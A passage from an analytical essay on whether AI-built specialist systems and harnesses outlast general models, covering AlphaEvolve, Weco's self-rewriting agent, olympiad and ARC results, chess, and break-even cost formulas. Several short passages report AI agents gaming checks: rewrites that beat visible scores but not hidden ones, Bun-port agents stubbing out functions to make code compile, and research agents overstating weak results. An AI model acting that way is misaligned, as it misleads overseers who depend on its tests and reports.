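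According to Aygün and colleagues, ERA reaches this level when it explores and integrates complex research ideas from external sources. This supports the reversal reading, since those ideas are human domain knowledge and the system does best when it has them. But the knowledge engineers of the 1970s had to decide which of an expert's rules to believe, whereas ERA can turn an idea into code, combine it with another and keep the result only if the score rises. More computation lets it try more combinations, while the supply of published ideas grows at the pace of human research.

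If the parcel firm's model read every paper on vehicle routing, computation would supply the labour of building its scheduler, using ideas that came from people. Neither reading describes this kind of case well, and it may be the most common kind.

### Can AI design a better harness than people?

Harness design is a good test because human engineers have recently put so much work into it. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent rewrite the harness of another agent, whose job was to improve programs. They compared the result with an agent that engineers at their own company, Weco AI, had developed over two years.

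The experiment used two loops.

1. The inner agent receives a set of programming and machine learning tasks and a fixed budget for each. It sees one set of scores while it works.
2. The researchers' code grades the agent's final programs on private data that the agent never sees.
3. The outer agent reads the inner agent's code and grades, and proposes a rewrite.
4. If the rewritten agent gets a higher private grade, it replaces the old one. Otherwise the system discards it.

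Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while the human-designed agent scored 0.749. The researchers then tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. The table gives each score with its standard error, and higher scores are better.

| Agent | Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | Machine learning contests (MLE-Bench) | Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | Machine learning research (FML-Bench) |
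|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9% |
| Final AI-designed agent | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1% |
| Human-designed agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0% |

The AI-designed harness clearly beat the human-designed agent in the programming contests. It probably also won at weather forecasting, although that benchmark has a single task and the researchers ran it only three times. The two nearly tied on both machine learning benchmarks. In the programming contests, the human-designed agent did no better than the stripped-down starting agent, so beating it was easier than "two years of engineering" suggests. Still, matching that work in eight days strongly supports the vindication reading.

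The ideas in the winning harness were mostly familiar. Its main change was to spread its effort over five styles of drafting, such as conservative changes and aggressive rewrites, and to choose among them with a method from 2002 known as UCB1. In its standard form, UCB1 picks the option j with the highest value of

x̄_j + √(2 ln n / n_j)

where x̄_j is the option's average score so far, n_j is how often the agent has tried it, and n is the total number of tries. The second term is large for options the agent has rarely tried, so it keeps returning to them. The new harness also shortened its prompts, by a factor of about 50 on two of the benchmarks, which left more of the budget for testing ideas.

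The rejected rewrites also closely resemble methods in the research literature, including separate populations of programs that occasionally exchange members, tournaments between candidates, and majority votes. Srikanth and colleagues say the rewrites share concepts with these methods but don't copy them directly. The outer agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, had presumably been trained on descriptions of many such methods. Those descriptions couldn't have shown which methods would help this agent on this budget, and most didn't help. Human research supplied much of the variety among the rewrites, which were then kept or rejected according to their private grades.

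People also built much of the process. They wrote the starting agent, chose the tasks, fixed the rule for accepting a rewrite and designed the harness that the outer agent used. When the researchers gave the outer agent an AI-designed harness instead, the average grade after 50 steps was 0.780, against 0.782 with the human-designed one. They call the comparison inconclusive because they ran each version only three times. So there is good evidence that AI can design a harness as good as a human one for improving programs, but not yet that an AI-designed harness is better at designing the next harness.

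### Is a good evaluator engineered knowledge?

Every system here needed a way to score its programs, and people built it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later study with AlphaEvolve, describes the evaluator as "typically provided by the user". If the evaluator contains the important knowledge, the case for vindication is weaker, because people still supplied that knowledge, only in a different file.

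Building an evaluation can take expertise. For *AUTOLAB*, senior researchers and engineers contributed tasks from their own work, and at least two other experts reviewed each one. Xu and colleagues hid the final test data, locked important files and ran an agent solely to find ways of cheating, because a search will exploit any flaw in its score. In Weco's experiment, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the visible scores and were rejected only because of their private grades.

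But people can define success without knowing how to achieve it. An evaluator that only measures success fits Sutton's lesson, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero. The Borg simulator also contains facts about machines and workloads, and Khurram Javed would prefer an agent to learn such a simulator for itself. Still, the engineers didn't need to know a good scheduling rule to build it.

In practice, people often put both kinds of knowledge into the score. Suppose the parcel firm writes its evaluator as

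g(h) = u(h) − c(h) + s(h)

where u(h) rewards short routes, c(h) penalises plans that break a rule, such as one that denies a driver a legal rest break, and s(h) gives extra credit for plans that keep neighbouring streets together. The first two terms state what the firm wants. The last is a dispatcher's advice about how to get it.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, suggests that such advice can be important. Experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and "reward landscapes" that best guided the system towards valid solutions. The constraints belong in c, but a score that someone has shaped to guide the search is closer to s. Finding that score through months of trial and error looks a lot like knowledge engineering.

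A firm could test how much the dispatcher's advice matters by removing it and giving the search ten times the computation. If the search then produces schedulers as good as before, the advice only saved computation, and it will be worth less as computation gets cheaper. If the schedulers are still worse, the advice contained something the search couldn't find.

The experiments so far favour the vindication reading on methods. Models and search found better matrix multiplication algorithms, competitive planning heuristics and a good harness with little or no advice about the particular problem, and stronger models generally did better. Much of the material they used still came from human writing. People also supplied the goals and constraints, and these studies show no sign that stronger models need fewer of them. That is closer to Khattab's position than to either vindication or reversal.

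This evidence comes almost entirely from problems that a computer can score, where search should do best. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve can't handle tasks that need experiments by hand, and VentureBeat observes that its successes within Google all had "airtight metrics". The parcel firm can measure a route's length in milliseconds, but it may need months to find out that a new schedule is driving away customers or drivers.

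## Do specialist systems keep their lead when general models improve?

The parcel firm's scheduler might plan routes better than any general model available when the firm built it, but be overtaken by one released six months later. If general models catch up, the firm should expect to delete the scheduler eventually, as the direct-use view predicts. If they don't, specialisation has some lasting advantage. Contests in programming, mathematics and puzzle-solving since 2024 give some idea of which is more likely.

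People built nearly all the specialist systems that general models have overtaken, so those cases are better evidence about Sutton's original lesson than about tools built by AI. Some of the overtaken systems were harnesses that called general models on every problem and so were not specialist systems in the strict sense.

### Programming contests

In 2024, OpenAI entered a system, o1-ioi, in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), an annual programming contest for school students. The system had ten hours to solve six problems and could submit up to 50 answers to each. To build it, OpenAI started with o1, a language model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and trained it further on programming. OpenAI's engineers also designed a procedure for choosing which answers to submit, described in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

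1. The engineers divided each problem into the subtasks that the contest scores separately, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. The model wrote code that produced 256 random test inputs, and more code that checked whether the inputs were valid.
3. The system put programs into the same group if they gave the same output on every test input.
4. It ranked the groups using a learned scoring function, the test results and a penalty for each earlier submission from the group. A random search on past IOI problems set the weights.
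5. It submitted the best program from the best group, moving between subtasks and starting with the hardest.

The system scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. Fifty random submissions per problem would have earned 156 on average, so the selection procedure added 57 points. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a more extensively trained general model, without this procedure. The researchers sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

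OpenAI also tested the models on simulated contests from Codeforces, a programming competition website. The results show how much each addition to o1 contributed.

| System | Codeforces rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | |
| o1-ioi: further training on programming | 1807 | 134 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 285 |
| o1-ioi with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 122 |
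| Early version of o3, without the procedure | 2724 | 510 |

On the usual rating scale, a contestant rated Δ points above an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

o3's rating is 510 points higher than the full o1-ioi system's, so o3 should win about 19 times out of 20. Most of the gain from selection came from an obvious filter, and the elaborate grouping and ranking added less than half as much as the filter did.

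o3 also learned to do part of what the engineers had designed. On problems where it was hard to check an answer, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs. This is close to a textbook case of the bitter lesson, since people built in a useful strategy and a model with more training then found a version of it. But o3 used much more training computation than o1, and OpenAI tested it after the contest, so the comparison doesn't tell us which approach was cheaper.

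The old procedure remained useful for other models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar combination of mass sampling, grouping by behaviour, ranking and rotating submissions to bring gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to the gold medal level at IOI 2025. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes another specialised pipeline, which combines curated problems, further training and repeated correction of answers. People were still building specialised pipelines for programming contests long after o3 had made o1-ioi obsolete, often to get more out of models they could run themselves.

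### Mathematical olympiads

In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialist systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. It combined a language model with the learning algorithm from AlphaZero. In training, it searched for proofs of millions of problems and learned from those that Lean accepted. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a symbolic engine for geometry. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of 4.5 hours.

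A version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several solutions in parallel, scored 35 the following year. It worked in ordinary language and kept to the students' time limit. It was a general model, but its makers had given it some specialist preparation in mathematics. Luong and Lockhart (2025) say in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that they trained it further on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, gave it access to a curated collection of good solutions, and put general hints about IMO problems in its instructions.

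In July 2026, Huawei and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu said their systems had scored full marks on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), as The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports. The investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the mathematics start-up Axiom Math, and all four scored 42 out of 42. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) adds that IMO organisers graded the two Chinese companies' answers, while agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the other four. Even if those grades are right, a contest on which every system scores 42 can no longer show whether specialists have an advantage.

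People designed AlphaProof, but it learned to prove theorems through search and practice. Like AlphaZero, it is a narrow system that learned its skill, so its defeat is stronger evidence against specialist systems keeping their lead than against knowledge engineering. AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine is closer to traditional engineering.

One specialised program, Lean's checker, did keep its place. It is fixed code that accepts or rejects a proof by exact rules, and a better general model doesn't make it less useful. The IMO can ask experts to read six solutions in ordinary language, but nobody would want to rely on human readers for a million proofs. Luong and Lockhart say DeepMind is still developing its formal systems, and they expect verified reasoning to be valuable alongside fluent language.

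### Nine days at the top of ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that changes the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. On 3 February 2026, the foundation announced that a system by the independent researcher Johan Land had solved 72.9% of the hidden puzzles, at $38.99 per puzzle. The next system on the leaderboard, GPT-5.2 Pro, had solved 54.2%.

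*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the system, which asked three general models for up to 29 solutions, some by reasoning about the puzzle as text, some by looking at a picture of it and some by writing code. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts together. Each judge's first choice received two points and its second choice one, and the two grids with the most points became the guesses. Land used judges because the most common answer to a hard puzzle was often wrong. On the public puzzles, the judges found seven more correct answers than a majority vote would have.

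On 12 February, Google announced a Deep Think upgrade that scored 84.6% (9to5Google, 2026). Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* calls it a "specialized reasoning mode", but it also does well in physics, chemistry and programming. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, another general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 77.1% at $0.96 a puzzle, slightly better than Land's score at about a fortieth of the cost.

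Land's system kept its lead for about two months, measured from its submission on 15 December 2025, although the announcements were only nine days apart. Land had written that his method should also improve the scores of stronger models, but that the gap between the combined system and the best model inside it would probably narrow.

The lead has narrowed partly because a harness built around a model can add only the puzzles that the model fails to solve, and better models fail on fewer. GPT-5.2 in its strongest ordinary setting solved 52.9% of the puzzles, which left 47.1 percentage points to gain. Land's system gained 20 of them at about 20 times the cost. A harness around a model that solves 77.1% could add at most 22.9 points.

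Of all the overtaken systems, Land's comes closest to being built by AI. AI tools helped with both the code and the design, though he directed the work and judged the results. In his failed experiments, prompts containing human advice on how to reason made the models produce less varied solutions and solve fewer puzzles.

### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3, the next test in the series, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the same hidden games. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

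The harnesses differed in what information Astra retained. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model selects which notes to carry forward from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, summarising a long history to make room for more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four. The costs are for the whole test.

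| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The headline figures come from different levels of reasoning effort. This makes little difference to the gap, which is 35.9 percentage points at maximum effort instead of 37.2. More surprisingly, Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter did far better than Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness, and cost less.

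OpenAI had found the same kind of problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. Sol could see its past moves and short notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later confirmed that these features make a large difference.

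This is good evidence that the software around a model can still matter a lot, but it gives little support to knowledge engineering, because neither feature contains any knowledge about the games. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and provides the same features in its own products, so the Standard harness removes something Astra normally has. We could equally describe the gap as what Astra loses without its memory.

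The gap also doesn't measure progress over time, since both results come from the same model on the same day. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement and doesn't come from a change of harness.

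ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. If so, a better model will eventually make the Provider Adapter unnecessary for this test. For now, other harnesses may also make up the difference. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with that harness, against 30.16% in the official test. Strands Agents is reporting on its own product, and the two scores are comparable only if both tests used the same games.

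ARC Prize tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run code. Astra built new tools for each game. In a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote separate programs to find paths, handle combat, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with what it saw. These are small specialist systems, and a general model built them without anyone telling it how the game worked. They need to last only as long as the game does. A parcel firm could similarly have a general model write whatever route planner the day's orders require.

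### How much harness does a strong agent need?

ARC-AGI-3 tests one kind of support, memory. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested several other kinds in machine learning engineering. Their main benchmark, MLE-bench, consists of past machine learning competitions and awards medals based on how the human competitors did. They changed the harness and kept the model, hardware and time limit the same.

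The largest gain came from letting the model work in a coding environment, where it can read files, run programs and respond to errors. Without this, the model writes a whole program in reply to a single prompt, and the harness runs it and reports any error. The strongest models tested, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, improved greatly when they could run code themselves.

The choice of method for directing the search made little difference. One harness always tried to improve the latest program, another always tried to improve the best one, and a third started from scratch each time. A fourth used UCB1, the rule that the AI-designed agent in Weco AI's experiment also adopted. The largest average difference, between UCB1 and starting from scratch, was 2.71 percentile points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.44 to 6.60, so the true difference could easily be zero.

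The researchers then removed the search method and ran the agent in one long session with a few basic tools, reminding it to continue whenever it stopped. This agent, called Malena, won significantly more medals than any of the four search methods. They next tried adding teamwork, using GLM 5.2 on 14 competitions.

| Version | Medal rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Malena alone | 55.7% | 48.2–62.9% |
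| With helpers to which it can delegate work | 45.2% | 38.1–54.8% |
| Three copies working separately | 52.4% | 42.8–61.9% |
| Three copies that can send each other messages | 33.3% | 23.8–40.5% |

None of the additions helped, and messages between agents apparently made the results worse. Malena also did at least as well as four published harnesses with every strong model in the study. On 30 competitions with GLM 5.2, it won medals in 62.5%, compared with 47.1% for the best of the other harnesses. On NatureBench, a newer set of scientific research tasks, it effectively tied with a harness called AiScientist. When both used Kimi K3, Malena beat the best published result on 26.7% of the tasks and AiScientist did so on 27.1%.

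People built all these harnesses and filled much of them with advice about how to search. Brilliantov and colleagues found in records of the agents' work that Malena did this for itself. It tried unusual techniques, kept useful code, and focused more on raising its score towards the end. A weaker model seemed to need more help. With Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, the published harness MLEvolve did better than Malena on average, though the difference in medals was within the margin of error.

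This study fits the ARC-AGI-3 results better than it first appears. In both cases, giving the model access to something it lacked, such as a place to run code or its own earlier reasoning, helped a lot. Telling a strong model how to search added little. The harness code that directs the model's search will therefore probably go out of date first.

Models in the study may have seen solutions to old competitions during training, and the researchers may have tuned Malena more carefully than its rivals, though they took steps to reduce both problems. The study also measures performance within a fixed time, and the simplest harness was not always the cheapest. Malena resends its whole history every turn, so GLM 5.2 cost about $12 a run with Malena, compared with about $2 with AiScientist. Renting the hardware for a day cost more than either.

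### Why chess engines are different

Stockfish, which *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* described as still unbeaten in 2025, is the best-known candidate for a lasting lead. Its main advantage over a general model is speed. Suppose a language model writes 200 tokens a second and needs 20 of them to consider one position. It then examines 10 positions a second, and Stockfish, at the 70 million it managed against AlphaZero, is 7 million times as fast. If a good search has to follow about b moves from each position, a program that is R times as fast can look further ahead by

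d = ln R / ln b

moves, counting each player's turn separately. With R = 7,000,000 and b = 6, d is about 9. A general model would need extraordinarily good judgement to compensate for seeing nine moves less.

Good judgement can compensate for some of the speed disadvantage. AlphaZero beat Stockfish despite a disadvantage of 875 to 1, but the language model in this example would have to overcome a disadvantage 8,000 times as large as AlphaZero's. Faster chips will help both the language model and Stockfish, since Stockfish can run on them too.

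These figures are a rough illustration and assume that the general model has to choose its moves by thinking in words. A model with a coding environment could write its own chess engine or run Stockfish. It would then play very well, but the engine, a specialist system, would do most of the calculation.

### When a model writes the player

A fairer test is to have the same model play a game directly and also write a program that plays it. Any difference then comes from how people use the model, not from which model is newer. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) do this in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* with a "code world model", a program that simulates the game.

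1. The language model reads the rules in ordinary language, along with records of some games.
2. It writes Python code that lists the legal moves, works out the position after each move and determines who has won.
3. A standard search program uses this code to play out many possible continuations, and chooses the move that leads to the best results.

The usual search method is Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising moves against rarely tried ones, much as UCB1 does. For games with hidden information, such as card games, *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) adds a function that guesses a complete history of the game consistent with everything the player has seen. The search can then use that history as if nothing were hidden.

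On a set of new board games, a program written by the language model and combined with search beat the model choosing moves itself. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) found the same in noughts and crosses and Connect Four. Lehrach and colleagues argue that the combination does better because search can look much deeper than the model does and can't make an illegal move if the code is correct. They add that the model only has to translate the rules into code, which it can do for many different games.

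AI wrote the game-specific part of this specialist, while people wrote the search and gave no advice on strategy. This makes it a good example for the vindication reading, since a general learner produced the narrow program and the search is a general method. It also suggests that specialists built by AI may fare differently from o1-ioi as general models improve. A better model would play better directly, but it could also write a better program for a harder game, so the specialist can improve along with its rival if a firm can afford to keep replacing it.

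The method has an important weakness. Lehrach and colleagues test the code by checking whether it correctly predicts what happens after each move in randomly played games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* shows that code can pass this test and still play badly, and it traces the problem partly to rules that rarely matter in random play. Suppose a rule applies to one move in 10,000, and the test checks 1,000 moves. If the moves are independent, the chance that the rule never comes up is

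(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

The code would probably pass its tests without the rule. An opponent who knows the rule could then aim for positions where it applies, and the search would not detect the danger because its simulated game omits the rule. A scheduler could fail in the same way if its test data included no public holidays.

### Which tasks favour a lasting specialist

Fixed rules, exact scoring, tight time limits and very high volume are often thought to favour specialists. The cases suggest that some of these features are better than others at predicting whether a specialist will keep its lead.

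| Specialist | Who built it | Time available | What happened to its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | People, though the model wrote its test inputs | Ten hours for six problems | A better general model overtook it |
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | People, with much of the skill learned | Up to three days for a problem | A general model with extra training in mathematics overtook them |
| Land's ARC-AGI-2 system | One person with help from AI | No tight limit for each puzzle | General models overtook it within months |
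| Harnesses for machine learning | People | 24 hours for a competition | A plain agent matched or beat them when the model was strong |
| Stockfish | People, with a learned network | Often seconds for a move | Still unbeaten in 2025 |
| Code world models with search | AI wrote the game, people wrote the search | Usually short, since the search must play every move | Ahead of the same model playing directly |

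Fixed rules and exact scoring aren't enough for a specialist system to keep its lead. Programming contests and formal proofs in Lean have both, but general models still caught up. This is probably because exact scoring, which lets engineers improve a specialist, also lets an AI company train a general model on the same kind of problem by reinforcement learning. Both features may still be necessary, because a fixed program soon goes wrong if the rules keep changing, and nobody can improve it reliably without a way to measure success.

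Tight time limits seem to matter more. A general model with hours to work can try many approaches and write its own tools, as Astra did, but it can't finish a sentence in a hundredth of a second. High volume has a similar effect, because a little computation for each decision adds up. The rule that AlphaEvolve wrote for Google's data centres, which is also a specialist built by AI, has to assign a constant stream of jobs, and running a large language model for every one makes little sense. The rule had already been in use for more than a year by 2025.

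Six cases can't establish a general law, and these aren't a random sample. Most come from famous contests that AI companies have a strong reason to win. No company is training its next model specifically to beat one parcel firm's scheduler, so specialist systems for obscure jobs may keep their lead longer than these examples suggest. But the scheduler's builders have fewer experts and less money than DeepMind had for AlphaProof, so their lead may be smaller to begin with.

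The scheduler also combines two kinds of work. It plans the morning's routes by comparing millions of possible orderings of addresses, much like searching chess positions, and I expect fixed code to keep doing that. Its rules for interpreting customers' notes or deciding which complaint is urgent are more like the advice in a harness, and a better general model is likely to take over that work first.

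## When is a specialist system cheaper than running the general model?

Even if a general model could plan routes as well as the parcel firm's scheduler, the firm would have to pay to run the model for every route. The scheduler costs a lot to build but almost nothing to run, so the choice depends heavily on how many routes the firm plans.

### The break-even volume

Let B be the cost of building the specialist system, s the cost of running it on one task, and g the cost of having the general model do the same task. Over N tasks, the specialist system costs B + N · s and the general model costs N · g. The two costs are equal when

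N = B / (g − s)

This is the break-even volume. Above it, the specialist system is cheaper.

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but counts tokens instead of dollars. In one test, software had to turn a written request into the right command. A model used 9,600 tokens to write code for this task, compared with 552 tokens each time it handled a request itself, so the code saved tokens overall after about 17 requests.

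Suppose, using invented figures, that a task is planning one van's route for one day, and that g is $0.05 and s is $0.0001. If AI labour builds the scheduler for $20,000, the break-even volume is about 401,000 routes. If human engineers build it for $400,000, the break-even volume is about 8.0 million. A firm with 2,000 vans that work 300 days a year plans 600,000 routes annually. It would recover the cost of the AI-built scheduler in eight months and that of the human-built one in more than 13 years.

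Now suppose that computation becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same.

| Builder | Build cost before | Break-even before | Build cost after | Break-even after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labour | $20,000 | 401,000 routes | $2,000 | 401,000 routes |
| Human engineers | $400,000 | 8.0 million routes | $400,000 | 80 million routes |

Cheaper computation cuts the saving on each route from about five cents to half a cent. The engineers' wages don't change, so the firm needs ten times as many routes to recover them. If AI does the engineers' work instead, the build cost B falls by the same factor as the costs per route, g and s, so the break-even volume doesn't change.

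The economic half of the bitter lesson is that each time computation gets cheaper, it pays to build a system by hand for fewer jobs. AI labour removes this effect but doesn't reverse it. Replacing people with AI lowers the threshold by a factor of 20 in this example, but only once. For the threshold to keep falling, building would have to get cheaper faster than running the general model. That could happen if models learned to write a scheduler with far fewer tokens but still needed as many as before to plan a route.

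The example also assumes that the number of tasks doesn't depend on their price. Trooskens and colleagues claim that businesses' use of models is growing faster than the price is falling, which would help human-built systems stay competitive. But cheaper chips won't give the parcel firm ten times as many parcels to deliver.

### Costs that computation doesn't reduce

Few systems are built with computation alone. Someone has to review the code, gather old orders and try the new routes with real vans. Let H be the cost of this human and physical work, p the price of a unit of computation, and b the units needed to build the system. If the general model uses G units per task and the specialist system uses S, then

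N = b / (G − S) + H / (p · (G − S))

Only the second term depends on the price of computation, and it grows as that price falls. Suppose the AI-built scheduler also needs $2,000 of human review. The break-even volume is then 441,000 routes at today's price, 802,000 if the price falls tenfold and 4.4 million if it falls a hundredfold. Sutton's economic argument still applies to any part of the job that people do.

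*Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) considers a five-step web automation job, such as copying a company's details into a table. If an agent calls a model at every step, 500 runs cost about $150, or about $15 if the system reuses most of its earlier work. A model can instead write the whole sequence of steps once, for at most ten cents, and a simple program can then repeat it.

On those figures, the fixed sequence pays for itself on the first run, or by the fourth if the alternative is the cheaper agent. But in Chundru's design, a person approves each sequence before it runs. If approval takes ten minutes at $60 an hour, the build cost rises from $0.10 to $10.10, of which computation is only 1%. The sequence then breaks even at 34 runs, or 337 against the cheaper agent.

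### Upkeep and a limited life

A scheduler also needs repairs, and it eventually goes out of date. If it lasts T years, costs m a year to maintain and handles v tasks a year, it is cheaper than the general model when

v > (B / T + m) / (g − s)

If the scheduler costs $20,000 to build and $5,000 a year to maintain, and lasts two years, the firm needs about 301,000 routes a year to break even. If the scheduler lasts only six months, the firm needs about 902,000 a year.

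The upkeep of Chundru's sequences depends on how often websites change. If a button has disappeared, the program stops, and the design allows a model to find the replacement without planning the whole job again. Chundru thinks major redesigns happen only once or twice a year, but he has no long-term data. In his tests, 6% to 20% of attempts failed to produce a usable sequence, and he relies on people to patch the failures. He works for Selfotix, and nobody outside the company has repeated the tests.

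### What AI labour costs

Unusually detailed cost figures are available for one large AI project, the port of Bun, a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs. In May 2026, AI agents translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. Bun's creator reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that the job covered 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days, with up to about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at once. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

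If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, the human version would have cost $900,000, more than five times as much. That gap is smaller than the factor of 20 in the scheduler example, and it leaves out the value of Sumner's time and of finishing in 11 days. Sumner says the team would never have stopped other work for a year to do the port, so the real alternative was to keep the old code and fix its bugs one at a time.

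Bun's Rust rewrite suited AI labour very well because the old code specified what the new code should do. Bun also had a test suite with more than a million checks, which worked on both versions because it was written in a third language. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days. Much of the remaining time went on making the code compile and pass its tests. A parcel firm without an earlier scheduler or tests would have to pay for both.

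Sumner also spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents. When he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced difficult functions with placeholders until he changed the instructions. Two copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code that another copy wrote, but 19 known bugs still got through. Many came from lines that look the same in both languages but do different things. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust removes from finished programs, so the step never ran.

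The team has fixed those bugs and since put the code through 11 rounds of AI security review and continuous automated testing. The $165,000 covers none of this later work. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so an outside check is useful. Willison (2026) found in his own copy of Claude Code the number of a Bun version that had not yet been officially released, which supports the claim that the Rust version was already in use.

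AI labour is much less useful when nobody can write the tests in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using models and more for chips. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

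The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested ideas on small datasets they picked by hand or made up, and presented the weak negative results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. A second model in a different harness failed in much the same way on one of the questions.

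Each agent spent less than half of its model credit, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have saved the papers. For a specialist system, B may therefore be low when a known method will do. If the firm needs a new method, it must still pay a researcher, and that cost belongs in H. The evidence is limited to two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

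### How fast is the general model getting cheaper?

Published estimates of the fall in g differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests. Among models that offered the best score for their price, that cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length.

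Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall. The capability-adjusted list price of a token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%), but it didn't fall during the first seven months of 2026. The data didn't establish any decline in the price of a completed task.

Zhu also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of completing a task has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. He can't test this estimate with his own data, because they include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier and rely on token counts taken once in mid-2026 and applied to earlier months.

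These results conflict less than they seem to. Gundlach and colleagues followed the cheapest models at each level of performance, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. When they included models that were poor value, the fall was almost half as large. Price per token can also mislead, since a model with cheaper tokens may use more of them per task.

The parcel firm needs routes of the same quality every year, so the cost of reaching a fixed standard is the best guide to g. But the firm gets the lower price only if it switches models. Zhu found that the price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year and nearly all of the improvement came from new models. Each switch requires more testing, which adds to the cost of running the general model.

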